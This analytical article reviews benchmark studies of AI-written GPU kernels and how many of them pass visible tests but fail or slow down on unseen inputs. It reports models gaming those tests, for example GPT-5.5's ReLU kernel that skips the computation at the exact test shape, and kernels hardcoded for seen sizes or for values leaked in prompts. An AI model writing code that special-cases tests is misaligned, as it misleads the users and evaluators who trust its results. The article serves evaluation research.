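Comparing two agents on the same tasks requires a paired test. Suppose one agent passes 18 of 24 tasks, and the other passes 14 of those 18 and no others. They differ on four tasks, all passed by the first agent. If each agent were equally likely to be the one that passed each of these tasks, the same agent would pass all four with probability 2 × 0.5^4, or 12.5%. To bring this probability below 5%, the agents would have to differ on at least six tasks, all passed by the same agent. One run of 24 tasks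 is therefore weak evidence for ranking agents that are a few tasks apart.

These calculations assume the tasks are a random sample, but AMD's team took the 24 operations from one community's collection of kernels. They also treat the eight unseen configurations as fixed, although a different eight could have produced more or fewer failures.

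## What the tests found about correctness and speed

When agents edited existing kernels in AMD's benchmark, most of the edited kernels still worked on unseen inputs. Kernels that agents wrote from PyTorch code failed more often. The table shows the lowest and highest result for each type of task among the eight pairings of agent and model that Younesian and colleagues tested.

| Type of task | Correct on visible inputs | Conditional correctness on unseen inputs | Range in the paper's appendix |
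|---|---|---|---|
| Editing HIP kernels | 95.8–100% | 93.6–100% | 91–100% |
| Editing Triton kernels | 97.7–100% | 90.9–99.4% | 90–100% |
| Writing HIP kernels from PyTorch code | 69.4–100% | 59.7–90.3% | 54–92% |

The appendix ranges are slightly wider, probably because they cover single runs, while the main results are averages of three. With 24 tasks in a run, 54% is 13 tasks and 92% is 22.

Cursor Agent with Opus 4.7 did best on HIP edits. None of its kernels failed the unseen test where the original passed, and they were 5.8 times as fast as the originals on average, so a large speedup doesn't have to make a kernel less general. Oddly, it also had the lowest score on visible inputs, where 3 of its 72 attempts failed. Those failures may have been occasional tolerance errors that didn't recur on other inputs, or the originals may have failed the unseen test on the same tasks, which would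 remove those tasks from the score.

On Triton edits, Cursor Agent with GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 99.4%, but its kernels were hardly faster than the originals, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.04. Its score may partly reflect caution, since an agent that changes little has few chances to break anything. The lowest Triton score, 90.9%, was barely better than the best score for kernels written from scratch. It means about 13 failed tasks in a run of 148 if the originals all pass.

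### How much of the 40% drop came from build failures

Younesian and colleagues conclude that correctness falls by up to 40% when agents write kernels from scratch. That figure is the difference between 59.7% and a perfect score. The 59.7% almost certainly belongs to Cursor Agent with GPT-5.4, which the appendix names as the worst affected pairing. But this pairing didn't have a perfect score on the visible inputs either, because only 69.4% of its from-scratch kernels compiled, though all of those were correct on these inputs.

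The table compares it with Codex, the best pairing in this category. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, assuming every kernel that passed on unseen inputs also passed on visible ones.

| | Cursor Agent, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 72 | 72 |
| Passed on visible inputs | 50 | 72 |
| Passed on unseen inputs | 43 | 65 |
| Worked on visible inputs, broke on unseen ones | 7 | 7 |
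| Seen-pass retention | 86% | 90% |

GPT-5.4 dropped about 10 percentage points from visible to unseen inputs, and 22 of its 29 failures were kernels that had never compiled. The 95% intervals for the two retention figures are 74% to 93% and 81% to 95%, and they would be wider if they accounted for repeated attempts at the same tasks. This is too little data to show that GPT-5.4's working kernels depended more on the tested shapes than Codex's did.

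Younesian and colleagues noticed that pairings with low compilation rates also did badly on unseen inputs. They suggest that models prone to build errors are also more likely to hardcode sizes. That may be true, but counting build failures as failures on unseen inputs would produce the same pattern by itself.

Better evidence of hardcoding comes from the four pairings whose from-scratch kernels all passed on visible inputs: Codex, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and Cursor Agent with Opus 4.7 and with Composer 2. No pairing scored above 90.3% on unseen inputs for from-scratch kernels, so each of these four had at least 7 of its 72 kernels fail, or at least 28 of 288 in total. The ordinary benchmark had recorded all 288 as correct.

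Some of those 28 failures could be due to errors in the benchmark. If the appendix figures are for single runs, every run failed at least two of the 24 tasks, and these may have been the same tasks each time. AMD later fixed a problem with large sums in two of the tasks, InnerProd and MaskedLanguageModel, but doesn't say whether it corrected the starting kernels or the checks. If the checks were rejecting correct kernels on large inputs, these two tasks would explain 6 failures per pairing, or 24 of the 28. Results for each task would settle this, but the paper gives only totals by category. The Feedforward kernel with room for 32 rows proves that hardcoding happened, but not how often.

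### Speed on unseen inputs

Kernels that still worked mostly kept their average speedup. For Triton edits, the generalisation gap was under 0.1 in either direction for every pairing. The mean speedup of edited HIP kernels often rose, by 23% for Cursor Agent with Opus 4.7 and by 21% with GPT-5.4. Younesian and colleagues think some unseen inputs contain more work that can run in parallel, which the optimised kernels could already exploit. Larger inputs would also make the fixed time it takes to launch a kernel matter less.

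The Triton gap could be small even if many kernels lost their speedup on unseen inputs, because a few kernels with large speedups dominate the average. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had a mean Triton speedup of 2.11, but the middle half of its 148 kernels had speedups between 1.01 and 1.34. If all 74 of those kernels lost their entire advantage on unseen inputs, the mean would fall by at most 8%, a gap of less than 0.1.

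For kernels written from scratch, Codex had a mean speedup of 5.20 on visible inputs and 5.50 on unseen ones. The second average leaves out the seven kernels that broke, but the first may include them. If it does, and those seven averaged 2.4 on visible inputs, the other 65 already averaged 5.50 there and did not get faster on average. If the seven instead averaged 9.6, the Feedforward kernel's speedup, the other 65 gained about 16%.

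In July 2026, Younesian and colleagues published later AMD results for six pairings on 44 tasks, but they used only visible inputs, so the results don't extend the unseen-input test. They also used no model newer than those in the April runs. All six pairings, including GEAKv3, scored 100% for correctness on the 20 HIP tasks. GEAKv3's kernels were very fast and would be especially interesting to test on new shapes. Neither set of results includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the two models that shared the work in the finite-element study.

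### New values at the same shape

Other teams added hidden inputs to KernelBench, where each task has one fixed shape. In *KernelBench-Verified*, seven models each wrote five kernels per problem in a single response, without running any code. The hidden tests kept the shapes fixed and used the standard inputs unchanged and multiplied separately by 3, 0.01 and −1.

On 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one model had a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. These were 26 of the 100 single-operation problems, seven of the 100 that chain several operations, and two of the 50 complete networks. Counting one kernel per model and problem, the share of kernels that failed this way could be anywhere from about 2% (if only one model failed on each of the 35 problems) to 14% (if all seven did).

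Negated inputs exposed the most failures. The most blatant was in GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU, which returned its input unchanged if the input was 4,096 by 393,216, the shape used in the test. The standard inputs contain no negative numbers for ReLU to replace with zero, so the answer was right, and the kernel ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch. For every other shape, it called an ordinary ReLU kernel, so it would have passed a test that changed only the shape.

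Other failures look like honest numerical mistakes. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for a chain of operations ending in group normalisation, which rescales groups of values using their mean and variance. The kernel calculated the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. When those two numbers are close, subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. Its output was off by less than 0.0001 on the standard inputs, by 0.236 on inputs three times as large, and by 0.089 on inputs a hundredth of the size.

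Some wrong kernels passed all four tests. Kimi K2.6 wrote one for a loss function that multiplies a 32,768 by 32,768 matrix by a list of ones and minus ones and averages the result. The kernel matched the list to the rows of the matrix instead of the columns. With about a billion random terms, the wrong average is almost the same as the right one. On a 64 by 64 matrix, the two averages would typically differ by about 0.005, more than twice what the tolerance allows, so testing with a smaller matrix would probably have exposed the mistake that testing with new values missed.

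*KernelBench-Verified* is better known for finding that GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Most of the drop came from comparing the kernels with a faster version of PyTorch, rather than from the hidden inputs. This version uses TF32, a mode that speeds up FP32 matrix products at slightly lower precision. On the single-operation problems, the hidden tests alone lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. On the chained operations, the switch to TF32 cut it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. The researchers timed every kernel on the standard inputs, so these figures don't show how fast the kernels run on the hidden ones.

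A tighter tolerance may also explain some of the failures. Du and colleagues ran the *KernelBench-Verified* checks on their collection of planted faults, and the checks caught 8.5 percentage points more of them than KernelBench's original test did. Of that gain, 4.0 points came from the new input values and 4.5 from the tighter tolerance. None of the checks could reach faults in the code for a partly filled last block, because the input shapes never changed.

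### Kernels that other projects had accepted

In *KERNELMUTATE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 838 CUDA kernels from three released collections, all written for KernelBench tasks. They also kept the input shapes unchanged. Their first check compared each kernel with the reference on five random FP32 inputs. It accepted 548 kernels, rejected 177 and was inconclusive for 113.

To find more revealing inputs, Li and colleagues planted single faults in 90 working kernels, producing 1,646 altered copies, and recorded which inputs exposed them. They then built a guided suite that searches a kernel's source for places where similar faults could occur and tries the matching inputs first. A second suite runs the same sequence on every kernel, including 21 patterns of values, such as very large numbers or mostly zeros, and inputs in FP16 and BF16. Each suite makes at most 32 calls per kernel.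 The table combines the findings of these suites and several simpler ones for the 548 accepted kernels.

| Result of the further tests | Kernels | Share of 548 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed on FP32 inputs | 136 | 24.8% |
| Failed only in FP16 or BF16 | 362 | 66.1% |
| Flagged only by other teams' tools | 12 | 2.2% |
| No failure found | 38 | 6.9% |

Of the 362 accepted kernels that failed only in FP16 or BF16, 359 didn't run on such inputs, and three returned wrong numbers. For example, an implementation of LeNet-5, a small neural network for recognising images, matched the reference on 48 FP32 inputs, but when it received FP16 or BF16 numbers, a type check stopped it before its custom kernel started. That is a failure if the contract includes those formats. Li and colleagues found no promise of FP16 or BF16 support for any of the three collections, and the public evaluation setting for the largest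 one was FP32. It would therefore be misleading to add these kernels to the other failures and call 93% of the accepted kernels broken.

The 136 FP32 failures are more worrying, but not all of them are clear defects either. One ReLU kernel returned the right output but also overwrote the negative numbers in the caller's input array, which could corrupt later calculations. Another added 0.000000000001 before taking a square root, so it returned finite numbers in some places where the reference returned infinity, which some people would consider an improvement.

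Harsh inputs can also make correct kernels fail. Li and colleagues ran their suites on the kernels from Sarkar's *The Correctness Illusion*. Both suites caught all ten planted bugs, but the fixed suite also flagged seven of the 16 correct kernels, all on inputs close to the largest numbers FP32 can hold. The guided suite flagged two. Five ordinary random inputs caught the same ten bugs without flagging any correct kernel, so this small set can't show that the new suites are better at finding bugs.

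The guided and fixed suites found failures in the same 692 of all 838 kernels, and the guided suite needed 26% less testing time. However, a much simpler combination of one set of boundary values and one set of other number formats flagged the same 692 kernels. The results support testing different kinds of input, but don't show that reading the source code first helps find more failures.

A version of MobileNetV1, another image-recognition network, passed all 24 scored comparisons because its main function called only PyTorch and never ran the custom kernel being tested. When Li and colleagues connected the kernel, it returned an array with three dimensions instead of four.

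### Accepted kernels at new shapes

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited 2,638 Triton kernels from the training data of a kernel-writing system, whose own checks had accepted them. Their verifier runs the kernels on inputs with different batch sizes, lengths and widths, skipping any input that the PyTorch reference can't handle. Of the kernels to which this test applied, 18.1% failed.

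The audit's headline figure, 39.5% of kernels broken regardless of tolerance, mostly reflects how kernels handle NaN and infinity. Of those 1,043 kernels, 868 did not propagate a NaN or infinity that the verifier had put in the input. Without that test, the figure falls to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha argue that a drop-in replacement for a PyTorch module should treat such values as PyTorch does, but the test is irrelevant if a kernel is only required to handle finite inputs. They also examined by hand 31 kernels that KernelBench's check had accepted and their verifier had rejected, and judged 16 to be broken, eight to depend on the choice of tolerance and seven to be outside the scope of the audit.

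A second audit covered 213 CUDA kernels from an archive by the company Sakana AI. The system that produced the kernels had marked them all correct. Thirty-seven (17%) failed at other input shapes. Only one failed the verifier's test of random and extreme values at the original shape.

Those two rates are higher than the 10% of from-scratch kernels that Codex lost in AMD's test. One possible reason is that AMD's agents could see several shapes for each task, while KernelBench-style tasks have only one. But the models, tasks and checks all differ too, so the comparison can't show how much the extra visible shapes helped.

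### Earlier results from Python

Stricter tests lowered scores for ordinary code before anyone applied them to kernels. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems. In 2023, Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which includes a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests. Models' pass rates fell by up to 29%. The models solve each problem in a single response, so EvalPlus doesn't measure how well an agent checks its own work.

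The 2026 finite-element study more closely resembles the agent tests because its agents could test their own code. Even so, 27% of their submissions failed on hidden inputs. For kernels, *KernelBench-Verified* cites a 2025 survey by Zhu and colleagues, who had a language model write new tests for KernelBench's single-operation problems. They found that the original check overstated correctness by 31%.

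### Which results can be compared

| Study | What the hidden inputs changed | Accepted code that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Younesian and colleagues | Sizes and shapes | 7 of 72 from-scratch kernels by Codex |
| *KernelBench-Verified* | Values | At least one kernel on 35 of 250 problems |
| Li and colleagues | Values, in FP32 | 136 of 548 kernels |
| Li and colleagues | Number format | Another 362 of the 548 |
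| Shah and Shrestha, Triton | Shapes | 18.1% of kernels where the test applied |
| Shah and Shrestha, CUDA | Shapes | 37 of 213 kernels |

These percentages measure different things, so they shouldn't be used to rank the studies. *KernelBench-Verified* counts problems, while the other studies count kernels. The tests also catch different failures. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel fails when the values change and passes when the shape changes, and the Feedforward kernel does the reverse. A kernel that rejects FP16 may pass both tests.

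Two studies of kernels from Sakana AI's archive found different numbers of failures. Of the 227 kernels Li and colleagues selected, 71 passed their first check, and 24 of those 71 then failed on other FP32 values. Shah and Shrestha found one such failure among 213. The two teams selected different kernels, set different tolerances and used different extreme values, and Li and colleagues counted changes to the input array as failures. Running both sets of checks on the same kernels would show which of these differences matters most.

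The studies agree that repeating the same kind of input adds little. Li and colleagues raised the number of random inputs from five to 32 and found failures in 179 kernels instead of 177. But Du and colleagues found that one ordinary random input plus one chosen for the problem caught 98.0% of their planted faults, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's usual five inputs. Part of that gain came from choosing and scoring the inputs on the same faults. On faults not used to choose it, the pair caught 94.8%.

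## What repeated selection on the same inputs does

Many systems that write kernels run a loop instead of letting an agent decide when it has finished. A model proposes a version, a script scores it, and the best version so far becomes the starting point for the next proposal. Every decision in the loop uses the same few inputs, so the loop keeps a change that makes the kernel faster on those inputs even if the kernel becomes slower on all others.

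In *Metal-Sci*, Gallego (2026) built such a loop for ten scientific computing tasks in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. In August 2026, Gallego added Metal-ZK, a suite of 12 cryptographic tasks, and examined why some kernels from the two suites failed on unseen inputs. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

### One round of the loop

Each task has a correct starting kernel, three seen configurations and one unseen configuration. In the fft3d task, for example, the kernel computes a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Its input is a cube of numbers with a side of 32, 64 or 128 in the seen configurations and 256 in the unseen one. A round goes as follows:

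1. The model receives the task description, its previous kernel and the best kernel so far, with the results of both. It writes one new kernel.
2. A script compiles the kernel, runs it on the three seen configurations and compares the outputs with a reference. A single wrong output gives a score of zero.
3. For each configuration, the script divides the kernel's speed by the most the hardware allows. The score is the geometric mean of the three fractions.
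4. The new kernel replaces the best one only if its score is higher.
5. The script tells the model whether each configuration passed and how fast it ran.

Metal-Sci ran eight tasks for 10 rounds, one for 15 and one for 25. After the last round, the script ran the best kernel on the unseen configuration and never showed the model the result.

The model can't run code itself, so it can't try other sizes. The prompts describe the score, require correct output, and never suggest exploiting the test.

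### How many gains carried over

Gallego counts a win when the final kernel is at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the seen configurations. The win carries over if the kernel is also correct and at least 5% faster on the unseen configuration.

| Suite | Completed runs | Wins on seen inputs | Wins that did not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal-Sci | 30 | 21 | 7 (33%) |
| Metal-ZK | 35 | 32 | 9 (28%) |
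| Both | 65 | 53 | 16 (30%) |

The 95% Wilson interval for the combined rate is 20% to 44%, and all the runs used one chip, an Apple M1 Pro.

Under the 5% cutoff, a kernel can lose most of its speedup on unseen inputs and still count as a success. In one Metal-ZK task, Opus's kernel was 44 times as fast as the starting kernel on seen inputs but 4.8 times as fast on the unseen one. Another successful kernel's speedup dropped from 8.36 times to 1.18 times.

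The cutoff is also small compared with the noise in some measurements. On heat2d, a simulation of spreading heat, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 beat the starting kernel, so both ended with that kernel unchanged. Yet Gallego measured these identical programs at 0.86 and 0.82 times the starting kernel's speed on the unseen size. Two of the seven Metal-Sci failures, both on a simulation of magnetism called ising, are drops of similar size, from 1.13 to 0.94 and from 1.09 to 0.88. Noise could explain those two drops but not the larger failures, such as a kernel that ran at a quarter of the starting kernel's speed.

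The results don't support a ranking of the three models either. In Metal-Sci, all six of Gemini's wins carried over to the unseen inputs, and Gallego called Gemini the most robust of the three. In Metal-ZK, at least three of Gemini's wins didn't carry over, and one of those kernels returned wrong answers.

### Fast code for the measured case

| Task and model | Speedup on seen inputs | Result on the unseen input | Cause |
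|---|---|---|---|
| fft3d, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | Fast routines only for the three seen sizes |
| sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Hand-tuned code only for the seen setting |
| binius_clmul, Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | A routine that runs out of registers |
| logup_gkr, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong output | A wrong constant in code that had never run |
| hmc, Opus 4.7 | 10.6 | Wrong output | Code for 32 dimensions used for 24 |
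| pippenger_buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | A method that relies on evenly spread data |
| wave3d, Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 | No room for improvement |

GPT-5.5's fft3d kernel calls one of three hand-written routines for inputs of length 32, 64 or 128. For any other length it uses the direct method, which multiplies every input by a separate factor for every output. At length 256 that takes 256 multiplications per output, while the starting kernel's fast Fourier transform needs eight steps, so the direct method does about 32 times as much arithmetic. The output is still correct, but the kernel is more than four times slower than the starting kernel. The fast routines share a table of 64 constants that covers lengths only up to 128, so GPT-5.5 could not have reused them unchanged at 256.

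The sumcheck task, a step in a type of cryptographic proof, shows that a rule in the prompt may achieve little. The task description forbids fixing parameters such as the degree at compile time. Opus's kernel complies with the rule by reading the degree at run time, but it uses hand-tuned code only for degree 2, the degree in every seen configuration. For any other degree, including the unseen configuration's degree of 3, it uses slower general code.

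When Gallego repeated this run, Opus rewrote the multiplication for the number system in the seen configurations and left the other number system's multiplication unchanged. This kernel had no check for degree 2, but its speed on the unseen input was almost the same as before, at 0.89. Both kernels were tuned for what the loop measured, though in different parts of the code.

Searching the code for conditions that test a parameter's value would find the branches in the fft3d kernel and the first sumcheck kernel, but not the problem in binius_clmul, which has no such condition. That task multiplies binary numbers without carrying, and Apple's GPUs have no instruction for this. Opus sped it up with a routine that keeps a 16-entry table for each thread. The seen configurations use a few copies of the routine per thread. The unseen one multiplies larger numbers and uses 15 copies, too many to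 fit in the registers, so each thread must keep moving data to and from slower memory.

Nine of the 16 failures were of this kind. In eight of the nine, the kernel gave the right answer on the unseen configuration but ran slower than the starting kernel. A test that checks only correctness on unseen inputs would have passed those eight and caught two or at most three of the 16.

AMD's test did measure speed, and working kernels mostly kept their average speedup, but an average can hide a slowdown like fft3d's. CANN-Bench, a benchmark of operations for Huawei's Ascend chips, includes speed on hidden inputs in its score. *ForgeKernel* (2026) describes the combined speedup as a weighted geometric mean, with a weight of 0.2 for the standard inputs and 0.8 for the hidden ones. By that formula, the fft3d kernel would score 2.95^0.2 × 0.23^0.8, or 0.38, a clear slowdown. A good speedup on CANN-Bench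 doesn't guarantee correct answers on every hidden input, so testers need to report correctness separately.

### Wrong arithmetic in code that never ran

The logup_gkr task multiplies and inverts numbers modulo a prime, and the kernel must support two primes. Every seen configuration used the larger prime, Goldilocks. Gemini wrote code for both primes, but the code for the smaller one, BabyBear, never ran during the search.

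That code multiplies by a stored approximation of the prime's reciprocal to find a remainder without a slow division. Gemini's constant was off by 5 in a number of about nine billion. An error of that relative size would pass a floating-point comparison with a tolerance, but here it can produce a wrong whole number, and Metal-ZK requires every digit to match. Gemini's kernel was 36.5 times as fast as the starting kernel on the seen inputs but failed on the unseen one. GPT-5.5 used the right constant in the same part, and its kernel kept a speedup of 27.2 times.

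The other kernel with wrong output was for hmc, which draws random samples from a probability distribution in several dimensions. Opus wrote versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, the three settings it had seen, and used the 32-dimension version for any other number. With 24 dimensions, the kernel processed 32 entries where only 24 existed. It still returned samples, but their spread was wrong by about ten standard errors, which a user who looked at only a few samples might not notice.

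### A method that suits the test data

In pippenger_buckets, each input number determines which of 65,536 buckets a point belongs to, and the kernel adds up the points in each bucket. The seen configurations draw the numbers evenly, so each bucket gets about the same number of points. The unseen configuration has the same number of points as one of the seen ones, but about 38% of its points go into a single bucket.

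Gemini's kernel gives each bucket to one thread, which adds its points one after another. With even data, all the threads finish at about the same time. With uneven data, most of them wait for the thread with the fullest bucket, and the speedup drops from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus's kernel for the same task uses a list large enough for the expected number of points and switches to a slow method when the list overflows. Its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18. Neither kernel checks for a particular size, so both would probably have passed a test that changed only the shape.

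### Gains that had nowhere to go

Some failures are harmless. The wave3d task simulates sound waves, and its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read and write memory. On the unseen size, Opus's kernel and the starting kernel both ran at 97% of the limit Gallego calculated for the chip, so no kernel could have been 5% faster.

Telling such cases apart from real overfitting takes judgement. Gallego used a language model, Claude Fable 5, to classify the failures, and required it to cite specific code or measurements for each decision. A second model classified 21 cases without seeing the first model's labels, and agreed with it on 15. On the simpler question of whether a kernel was tuned to the test or harmless, the two agreed on 18. The disputed cases included Opus's kernels for ising and for a fluid simulation, which the second model attributed to noise. The split between kinds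 of failure depends on these labels, though the overall count of 16 does not.

### When the task description reveals the unseen input

An unseen configuration is only useful if the model isn't told what it is. Three of the 12 Metal-ZK task descriptions revealed it by mistake. One concerned Kyber and Dilithium, two public standards for encryption and digital signatures. Both use a Fourier transform on whole numbers modulo a prime, which is 3,329 for Kyber and 8,380,417 for Dilithium. The seen configurations used Kyber's prime and the unseen one used Dilithium's, but the description gave the prime as "3329 or 8380417".

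GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for each prime. Its kernel was 3.92 times as fast as the starting kernel on the seen inputs and 4.08 times on the unseen one. Three kernels for the other two tasks also had dedicated code for the configuration revealed in the description. Gallego counts these four kernels as successes in the 30% figure. Leaving them out gives 16 failures among 49 wins, or 33%.

To measure the effect, Gallego removed the revealing text and reran all three tasks with both versions of the description. The table gives the speedup on the unseen configuration. An asterisk marks kernels with code written specifically for that configuration.

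| Task | Model | Description reveals it | Description does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber transform | Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Kyber transform | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Kyber transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.31* | 0.68 |
| Keccak hash | Opus 4.7 | 14.03 | 15.95 |
| Keccak hash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.30* | 11.01 |
| Keccak hash | GPT-5.5 | 10.49* | 10.53 |
| Hash chain | Opus 4.7 | 17.43 | 16.82 |
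| Hash chain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.33* | 20.32 |
| Hash chain | GPT-5.5 | 20.90 | 20.79* |

Seven of the nine kernels passed when the description revealed the configuration, and eight passed when it didn't. In the two hashing tasks, the seen and unseen configurations use the same core function, so a fast general kernel did well on both and the dedicated code made little difference. Dilithium's prime is much larger than Kyber's, which rules out some of the shortcuts that work for Kyber. GPT-5.5's speedup on Dilithium fell from 2.31 to 0.68, which is a slowdown.

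That one pair of runs would be weak evidence on its own. The other two models' results changed in the opposite direction on the same task, and they also varied between runs with the same description. With the revealing text, Opus's kernel had a speedup of 2.21 in the original run and gave wrong output in the repeat, while Gemini's speedup fell from 3.96 to 0.54. Chance can therefore cause changes as large as GPT-5.5's. The code is better evidence, because GPT-5.5 wrote a routine for Dilithium's prime in both runs where the description mentioned it, but not in the run where it didn't.

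A tester can guard against such leaks by searching every prompt for the unseen values before the first run. Gallego automated this search in the repeat experiment. AMD's tool guards against a different leak by writing the unseen configurations to a folder that Git ignores, so nobody accidentally publishes them with the code.

### Values a model can guess

Removing the unseen setting from the task description didn't always keep it secret. In the hash-chain task, that setting was a hash length of 32 bytes. GPT-5.5 still wrote dedicated code for 32 bytes, the usual length in SPHINCS+, a published signature scheme. It had tuned the code for every length it covered, so the kernel was fast at 32 bytes too. The result shows that GPT-5.5 had learned the standard, but is weaker evidence of how its code handles an unfamiliar length.

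Cryptographic primes have the same weakness. Only a handful are in common use, such as 3,329, 8,380,417 and 12,289, and a kernel can include a branch for each. A test that withholds one of them partly measures recall from training. In the hmc task, 24 dimensions was also a fairly obvious choice, halfway between 16 and 32. GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for 8, 16, 24 and 32 dimensions and a general version for the rest. At 24 dimensions, its kernel was 18.6 times as fast as the starting kernel.

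Sizes are harder to guess if the tester avoids round numbers. If the tester picks a size uniformly at random from 100,000 values after the model has finished, a kernel with special code for 100 sizes has at most a 0.1% chance of covering it. The ising and fluid-simulation tasks used unseen grids with sides of 1,536 and 192. According to Gallego, these sizes revealed GPT-5.5's overfitted kernels only because the models had prepared for powers of two, which these sizes are not.

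By the same reasoning, a fixed list of awkward sizes loses value once it is public. AMD's paper gives 37, 131 and 4,003 as examples, and a future model may have learned all three. Drawing a new awkward width for each test would serve the same purpose and be harder to anticipate.

Random sizes protect only against code written for individual values. A kernel can treat whole ranges differently, such as with fast code up to 2,048 and neglected code above it. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, Gallego found that a strategy based on ranges inflated the measured score about 47 times as much as one based on individual values. Random sizes also wouldn't have exposed the bucket kernels, which depended on how the data was distributed, or the constant in logup_gkr, which mattered only for the other prime. To catch those, the tester has to vary the data and run every part of the code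 that the contract covers.

### How many configurations a loop needs

The risk of overfitting depends on how many configurations the loop uses and how much it reveals about them. Gallego gives a bound for the worst case. Suppose the configurations are a random sample from all those the kernel might meet. With probability at least 1 − β, the kernel's true average score is no more than r below its measured score, where

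r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

- B is the range of possible scores, the highest minus the lowest.
- N is the number of configurations in the sample.
- k is the total number of bits of feedback over all rounds. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the new kernel beat the best one so far.
- β is the accepted probability that the bound fails.

The bound builds on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For one kernel chosen before anyone draws the sample, the measured average exceeds the true one by r or more with probability at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). In a loop, the feedback influences which kernels the model writes, so the kernels are no longer independent of the sample. But k bits of feedback can take at most 2^k values, so the loop could have led to at most 2^(k+1) kernels, counting those from every round and the starting kernel. If the probability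 of an error of r or more is at most β/2^(k+1) for each kernel, the probability that any of them has such an error is at most β. Setting exp(−2Nr²/B²) equal to β/2^(k+1) and solving for r gives the formula.

For ten rounds with one bit each and β = 0.05, the numerator is 11 × 0.693 + 2.996 = 10.62. With N = 3, r is B√(10.62/6), or 1.33B, which is more than the full range of scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing r to 0.1B requires an N of 10.62/(2 × 0.01), or about 530.

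| Feedback | Bits (k) | r with three configurations | Configurations needed for r = 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one kernel chosen in advance | 0 | 0.71B | 150 |
| One bit in each of ten rounds | 10 | 1.33B | 530 |
| Three 64-bit speeds in each of ten rounds | 1,920 | 14.9B | 67,000 |

The first row applies Hoeffding's inequality directly and shows that three configurations would be too few even without a loop. Each bit of feedback then adds about 35 configurations to the number needed.

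The last row describes the feedback in Gallego's loop, but it is pessimistic because the model receives only about four digits of each speed. At 13 bits per speed, the loop would need about 13,700 configurations. With one-bit feedback and one second per configuration, a round of 530 configurations would take about nine minutes, which is long but feasible for an overnight run.

Gallego also proves that no bound of this kind can be much tighter, because a program that recognises its configuration can inflate its score in proportion to √(k/N). The proof checker Lean verified both results, assuming two classical inequalities.

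The bound is a guide rather than a prediction for these suites. Gallego chose the three configurations by hand rather than at random, so the bound doesn't strictly apply. It also covers the worst case, whereas most of the 53 wins carried over. And it concerns only the average score, which can be excellent even if the kernel fails at a few sizes.

### Loops that overfit less

Other research suggests that repeated selection does little harm when the test set is large. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents improve machine-learning models on eight datasets. The agents submitted successive versions and saw only each version's score on a validation set of at least 5,000 examples. These scores stayed close throughout to the scores on a separate set that the agents never used.

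Bertran and colleagues then replaced the score with one bit indicating whether the new model was the best so far. The agents did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. If the same held for kernels, a loop could hide the individual speeds and lose little. But the experiment included no kernels, and a model that optimises a kernel may need feedback on which size is slow.

Overfitting did appear when the agents could read the validation examples and had instructions to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points where the validation score reached a new best, it was more than 10% better than the result on the separate data. Gallego's loop resembles this second experiment in that the models knew the seen configurations and their kernels could check which one they were running on. But Gallego gave no such instructions, and three configurations are far easier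 to fit than thousands of examples.

The type of feedback may matter as well. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks that each combine five to ten tasks. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, its final entry falsely ranked first in 49% of trials on average. When it saw the per-task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the figure was 95%. The attacks were deliberate and used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem. Still, a kernel loop that reports the speed of each configuration gives the model the richer kind of feedback.

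A loop can also require stronger evidence before accepting a change. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let a model revise a classification program over 200 rounds, always testing on the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples. With existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Their method returns only the decision to accept or reject and becomes stricter as the number of possible histories grows. It accepted no false improvements, and the final programs were about as good as those from the best alternative.

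Three configurations can establish little about whether a new kernel is faster than the old one. Suppose a tester uses a simplified version of the test and counts the configurations on which the new kernel is faster. If each kernel were equally likely to be faster on a random configuration, the new one would be faster on all three with probability 1/8, or 12.5%. For an overall error rate of 5% and one candidate per round, the rule that Sun and colleagues use allows an error rate of at most 1.25% in the first round. Even a kernel that was faster on every configuration would need at least seven configurations to pass that round, and more in later rounds.

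The same arithmetic applies to the unseen configurations if a tester uses them more than once. Suppose a kernel fails the final test, and the tester keeps restarting the loop until some kernel passes. Each test result then helps determine which kernel is kept, even if the model never sees that result. After ten attempts the tester has used ten bits of feedback, as many as in the one-bit example above, and needs new configurations for an independent test.

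## When code for fixed inputs is acceptable, and how its limits are enforced

A test with unseen shapes fails a kernel that works for only one shape, even if nobody will ever run it on another. *KernelBench-Verified* keeps its input shapes fixed for this reason. It argues that hand-written kernels beat general libraries mainly because their programmers know the sizes in advance, so testing other sizes would measure "robustness to shape changes rather than optimization quality".

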